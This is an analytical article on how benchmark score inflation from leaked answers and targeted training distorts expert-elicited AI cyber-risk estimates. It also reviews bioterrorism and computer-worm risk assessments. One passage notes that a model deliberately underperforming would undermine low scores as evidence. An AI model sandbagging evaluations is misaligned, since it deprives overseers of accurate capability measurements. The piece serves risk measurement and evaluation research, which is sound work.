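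Developers may soon stop reporting the scores that existing risk models depend on. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was considering whether to report CTF benchmarks for future models, and that CyberGym and work on real software reflected ability better. If developers drop Cybench, SaferAI's analysts will have to run it themselves or ask the experts again about a different test.

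## What inflated scores do to elicited probabilities

An expert who estimates the chance of harm from a model with a certain score is judging both how skilled such a model probably is and how much harm would follow from that skill. Score inflation makes the judgement about skill wrong but can leave the judgement about harm sound. Because the expert gives a single number, an analyst who reuses it later can't correct only the judgement about skill.

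### Two judgements in one number

Suppose a model's hazardous skill can be low, middle or high. To get the chance of harm given a score, take the chance of harm at each level, multiply it by the probability that a model with that score is at that level, and add up the results:

P(harm | score) = Σ P(harm | skill) × P(skill | score)

The formula holds if the score matters only as a sign of skill, so that two equally skilled models are equally dangerous whatever they scored. This is a reasonable approximation, although a high published score might attract more criminals to a model.

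The numbers in this table are illustrative. An expert believes that a crime group would complete one step of an attack 28% of the time with a low-skill model, 38% with a medium-skill one and 60% with a high-skill one. When the expert makes these estimates, most models with a top score are highly skilled. Later, leaked test answers and targeted training let weaker models reach the same score.

| Skill of the model | Chance of harm | Share of top scorers when the expert answered | Share of top scorers after decoupling |
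|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance of harm given a top score | | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The expert's beliefs about harm are as good as before, but an analyst who looks up a top score in the old mapping still gets a probability of 0.55. If the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, as SaferAI assumed in its pilot, the error is larger than it looks, because correcting it cuts the model's contribution from 30 percentage points to 16.

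The size of the error depends on how much the expert thinks skill matters. Another expert might have put the chance of harm at 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 for the three levels. This expert would also have answered 0.55 at first, but the correct figure after decoupling would be 0.53. An analyst who recorded only the answers can't tell the two experts apart, so doesn't know whether to lower the estimate by 14 points or by two.

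The chance of harm at a given level of AI skill can also change for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Group B in the pilot thought that few criminals know how to set up an AI model to work effectively. If more of them learn, a model with the same skill will do more damage, while better defences would reduce the damage.

### Observing a high score and causing one

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, but a developer could train it on the published solutions until it solved all of them. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts' curve put a crime group's chance of success at 40–65% with a model that solves all of Cybench, compared with 30–35% with GPT-4o and other models of the time. The retrained GPT-4o would be about as useful to the group as the original, so 30–35% would still be the right range.

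The experts estimated what someone should conclude from observing a high score. They could reasonably assume that a model that solved the hardest tasks had become better at hacking. Training on the solutions changes the score directly and leaves the skill where it was. In causal inference, the operator "do" marks an intervention of this kind:

P(harm | do(score = high)) = P(harm)

If the intervention changes only the score, the chance of harm stays the same. The mapping contains P(harm | score = high), a different and usually larger quantity.

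Real developers do some of both. The decoupled shares in the table would result if three in every eight top-scoring models earned their scores in the way the expert imagined, while the other five relied on leaks or drilling and had low or middling skill in about equal numbers. The expert's estimate fits the three but not the five, and an analyst can't tell from the score which kind a model is. Targeted training that also teaches some real hacking falls in between, because it raises both the score and the skill, though skill may rise less than the score suggests.

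### How much a high score is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a high score loses its value as evidence. An analyst takes the odds that a model has a hazardous skill and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of skilled models that score high divided by the share of unskilled models that do. The figures are again illustrative, with a starting chance of 20%, or odds of one to four.

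| | Before leaks | After leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled models that score high | 90% | 95% |
| Unskilled models that score high | 5% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.9 |
| Chance of skill after a high score | 82% | 32% |

Before the leaks, a high score turns a 20% suspicion into something close to a firm conclusion, but afterwards it raises the suspicion only to 32%.

A partial leak is enough to cause this. The second column follows from the first if every model, skilled or not, has a 47% chance of reaching the high score through leaked answers and otherwise performs as before. Skilled models gain little, since most would have scored high anyway, but the share of unskilled models that score high rises tenfold.

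Under the same assumption, a low score remains about as informative as before. Leaks roughly halve the share of low scorers in both groups, from 10% to 5% among skilled models and from 95% to 50% among unskilled ones, so a low score still lowers the analyst's probability from 20% to about 2.5%. An inflated benchmark can still help show that a model lacks a skill, unless the model is deliberately underperforming.

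### When skill outruns the score

The old number can also be too low. Suppose some models reach a fourth level of skill that none had when the expert answered, and the chance of harm at this level is 0.85. If 5% of top-scoring models now have middling skill, 35% have high skill and 60% are at the new level, the chance of harm given a top score is 0.74, but the mapping still gives 0.55.

Something similar has probably happened at the top of Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solve every task, so the mapping assigns them the same probability, although Mythos Preview is clearly better at hacking.

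Both errors can occur in one mapping. If weaker models have learned some of the answers and the test is too easy for the strongest, the probabilities are too high in the middle of the scale and too low at the top. Lowering all of them would correct the middle but make the top worse.

### Errors along an attack chain

Risk models multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, so an error at every stage compounds. If each stage of a five-stage attack has the probability from the first example, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time at 0.55 per stage and 1.2% at 0.41, so the old mapping overstates the risk more than fourfold.

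This simple product exaggerates the difference, because the same model attempts all five stages, and a model that is weak at one will probably be weak at the others. A better calculation finds the probability of completing the whole chain at each skill level, then averages across levels. It gives 6.3% with the original shares and 2.7% after decoupling, so the original shares overstate the probability by a little more than a factor of two. Experts who follow SaferAI's instructions closely should come nearer to this result, because they estimate each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and a model that has got that far is more likely to be skilled.

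Some parts of an attack limit the error from inflated scores. An intruder who can either trick an employee or exploit a flaw in a public server needs only one of the two to work. If the two routes are independent, at least one succeeds 80% of the time when each has a 0.55 chance, and 65% of the time when each has a 0.41 chance. The relative gap is smaller than for a single route. Murray and colleagues also make no adjustment for AI at stages that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time without it, so inflated scores can't affect the estimates for those stages.

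The benchmark also informs estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do. If an inflated score raised each of these estimates by 20%, the estimated annual loss would rise by another 73%. Combined with the doubling in the five-stage chain, this increase would make the estimated annual loss about four times too high.

The ranges that experts give around their estimates don't reveal the error caused by an inflated score. SaferAI's simulation draws all the values in each run from a single expert, so an expert who trusts the benchmark too much does so in every part of the model. If the experts differ in how far they trust it, the results will spread more widely. But if they all assume that nobody trained on the benchmark's answers, every run errs in the same direction and the spread doesn't widen.

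### Why a flat discount fails

Cutting every probability by a fixed proportion is the simplest correction, but it can go too far because some experts may have already allowed for inflation. In the first example, a cut of a quarter correctly turns 0.55 into 0.41. But suppose that two experts agree about harm, and one took a top score at face value and answered 0.55, while the other suspected leaks and answered 0.41. Only the first answer needs correcting. Cutting both by a quarter gives 0.41 and 0.31, which average 0.36 instead of the correct 0.41.

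The notes from SaferAI's pilot contain several discounts of this sort. For Network Tools, the second-easiest of the five tasks, one expert wrote that the program was a "toy" made for a competition and that a model able to break it would do worse on complex software. The same expert marked down Unbreakable because so much has been published on the technique. Another suspected that the time human teams needed for Unbreakable was a misleading guide to its difficulty. None of them stated how many points they had subtracted because of these doubts. One of the two members of group B with complete answers, whose estimates ran from 25.5% to 38%, left no written reasons. Nobody asked the experts what their estimates would have been if they had fully trusted the test.

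Group B instead mainly doubted that solving puzzles helps much in a real network, which is a judgement about harm given skill. If scores are inflated, its estimates still need lowering, but by a smaller percentage than group A's, so no single percentage cut is right for both groups. For example, a model might appear to solve Frog WAF, the hardest task in the pilot, when its real skill only matches Unbreakable, an easier task. Correcting for this would lower group A's average estimate from 72% to 39%, a cut of nearly half, and group B's from 38% to 30%, a cut of about a fifth.

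Analysts could avoid much of this difficulty by asking each expert to estimate separately the chance that the model solved the task by its own skill and the chance of harm if it did. The first estimate would reflect the expert's doubts about leaks, and an analyst could update it without changing the second.

### Inflation on an unsaturated benchmark

SaferAI uses only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. A benchmark could meet this condition even if a new model had memorised solutions to 16 of its 40 tasks. If the model solved a quarter of the other 24 by skill, it would score 22 out of 40, or 55%, compared with 25% on a clean version of the test. A more skilled model that had also memorised the 16 solutions and solved half of the other 24 would score 70%. The benchmark would still rank the two models correctly and have plenty of room at the top.

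Checking for near-perfect scores detects training on the benchmark's data only if that training covered almost the whole test. Ranking the tasks by difficulty doesn't help either, since a hard task is easy for a model that was trained on its published solution.

Inflated scores can distort probability estimates most in the middle of the scale, where the best models score on an unsaturated benchmark. In the pilot, group A's average rose by 19 points between Unbreakable and the next task, Just Another Pickle Jail, the largest step between any two tasks. If one leaked solution made a model seem to have crossed that gap, group A's estimate would change more than if a model seemed to move from the second-hardest task to the hardest.

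### Correcting the score

With an audit set, an analyst can keep the experts' probability estimates and replace only the score. The tester runs the model on fresh tasks of matching difficulty, works out what a model with that result would have scored on an uninflated benchmark, and looks up the experts' estimate for that score. In the example with 16 memorised tasks, the analyst would use 25% in place of 55%.

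SaferAI's mapping depends on the hardest task a model can reliably solve, so the audit set needs tasks at every level of difficulty and the model needs several attempts at each. Any error in the audit passes into the probability and then along the chain. The correction does not help when a benchmark is saturated, and it counts leaks twice if the experts had already allowed for them.

Showing the audit results to the experts and asking them to revise their answers would reduce that double counting. A little evidence suggests that experts notice wrong numbers. Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 baseline probabilities in one risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the set to a security expert, who objected to all three. The test involved one person and estimates for a world without AI, so it doesn't show that experts would catch a mistaken view of a benchmark.

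A more thorough repair would add the AI model's hazardous skill to the risk model, between the benchmark score and the stages of the attack. SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked quantities in which each one's probability depends on those leading into it. When scores stopped tracking skill, analysts could change the link from score to skill and leave the links from skill to harm alone. Murray and colleagues intend to explore a related idea, using several benchmarks together to inform one underlying measure of capability. So far, each quantity in their models depends on a single benchmark.

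Using several tests would restore some of the lost evidence. Two tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 would together raise a 20% suspicion to 47% if their errors are independent. If the same published write-ups inflated both scores, the second test would add much less. In their report on the pilot, Murray and colleagues therefore recommend combining evaluations whose weaknesses are unrelated. A question test and a simulated network are a better pair than two sets of old CTF challenges.

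### Asking about skills and trial results

Experts can also estimate harm without hearing about a benchmark. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published two risk assessments that start from the result of a study on people.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by GovAI's Luca Righetti, concerns attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five and engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and it defines three thresholds for AI. AI crosses the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial finds that it enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It crosses the planning threshold if it helps such people write an attack plan in two weeks that a panel of judges rates at seven out of nine on average. It crosses the virus-discovery threshold if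 it helps experts produce a virus design that most of a panel of judges thinks likely to cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19. Righetti argues that it doesn't matter how AI produces these effects, as long as other tools would not have produced them.

His risk model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with enough money, grouped by education
2. the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory
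3. the share who could also get past obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the number of deaths

The trial result raises the second quantity from 1% to 11% for science and engineering graduates. If AI crosses the laboratory and planning thresholds, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows from about 89,000 to 981,000, and Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Among the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work, the median estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%.

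This calculation uses no test scores, so leaked answers to a virology test can't affect it. The difficulty is in the trial instead. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports experts' concern that uncertain biological data, varying local conditions and the role of hands-on knowledge make it hard to measure uplift, set a baseline and follow changes over time. The 2025 trial with novices was too small to rule out a ten-point rise.

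Halstead and Righetti (2026) took the same approach to hacking in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms (malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They argue that the main obstacle to building one is what they call an elite exploit, which is attack code that needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, and works on more than ten million systems.

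We have more direct historical evidence about what happens when attackers obtain such code than about most other steps from skill to harm. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. The attackers needed only access to the exploits, not the skill to write them, and a capable AI model would provide roughly that access.

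With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti then surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and superforecasters in each round. They asked participants to imagine a study at the end of 2025 in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work, and to assume that anyone could download the model and use it without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a world where AI stopped improving. The median estimate of expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

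The survey shows that the approach still has a weakness. The median expert did not expect AI to reach this point until 2031, and the median superforecaster did not expect it until 2029. Their estimates may therefore include the effects of AI in general advancing faster than they expected. The epidemic forecasts based on a virology score may have the same problem.

The other weakness is that somebody still has to decide whether a real model meets the condition. Halstead and Righetti wrote that AI had not met it, because the public had no access to a version of Claude Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would meet it, and they had not examined its skills in depth. A benchmark score might well influence that decision, so inflated scores could still distort it. Still, the people who test AI models would judge the model's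 skill, and they could revise their view with every new model without changing the security experts' estimate of the harm.

### Asking about a named model

The most direct alternative is to drop the mapping. One critic of SaferAI's method would show experts an actual model before its wide release, tell them everything it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. The critic doubts that benchmark scores are much help in predicting the impact of a model such as Mythos Preview. Multiplying a chain of estimates also leaves out reactions that could matter more than any single step. Criminals may launch many more attacks if they pay well, and companies may spend more on defence as their losses grow.

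SaferAI's researchers answer that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. They point to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which estimates built from smaller parts were better, but admit that these may not apply to AI risk. They also want to know which steps of an attack contribute most to the total, so that defenders can decide where to spend money. They largely agree with the critic about benchmarks. They think relying on only two is probably the main limitation of their current models, and some of their experts objected that a task had little to do with the attack step in question. They are working on adding logs of test runs, reports of real incidents and results from simulated networks.

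The critic doubts that agreement on narrow questions is an advantage. If experts agree about every step but not about the total damage, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and a model that uses only the steps leaves out that disagreement. SaferAI's researchers reply that people who answer one broad question may be picturing different attacks, so some of their disagreement may be about the scenario rather than the risk.

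The worm survey asked both kinds of question. Participants broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed about some of its parts, such as how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. The critic describes the opposite pattern. The survey had about 20 participants, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a broad question doesn't have to produce scattered answers.

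On score inflation, the critic has the stronger case for a model that already exists. Experts who can try the model and read the logs of its attacks don't have to infer its skill from a score, though they may still rely on published scores if they receive little else. But their answer covers only that model, so a government can't use it to judge what to expect from next year's models. For that, experts need to estimate the harm from a described level of skill.

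SaferAI's researchers would like to ask security experts both kinds of question and use the broad estimates to check the detailed ones, but they have lacked the time and money. Human experts' estimates for one attack scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so a panel that began work on one model could finish as its successor came out.

Real events could eventually test both kinds of estimate. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift studies report their results. One of their risk models already predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain type once AI models solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If scores reached that level and attacks did not increase, inflated scores or better defences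 could explain this. Attack rates and AI models are changing so fast that it would be hard to tell which explanation was right.
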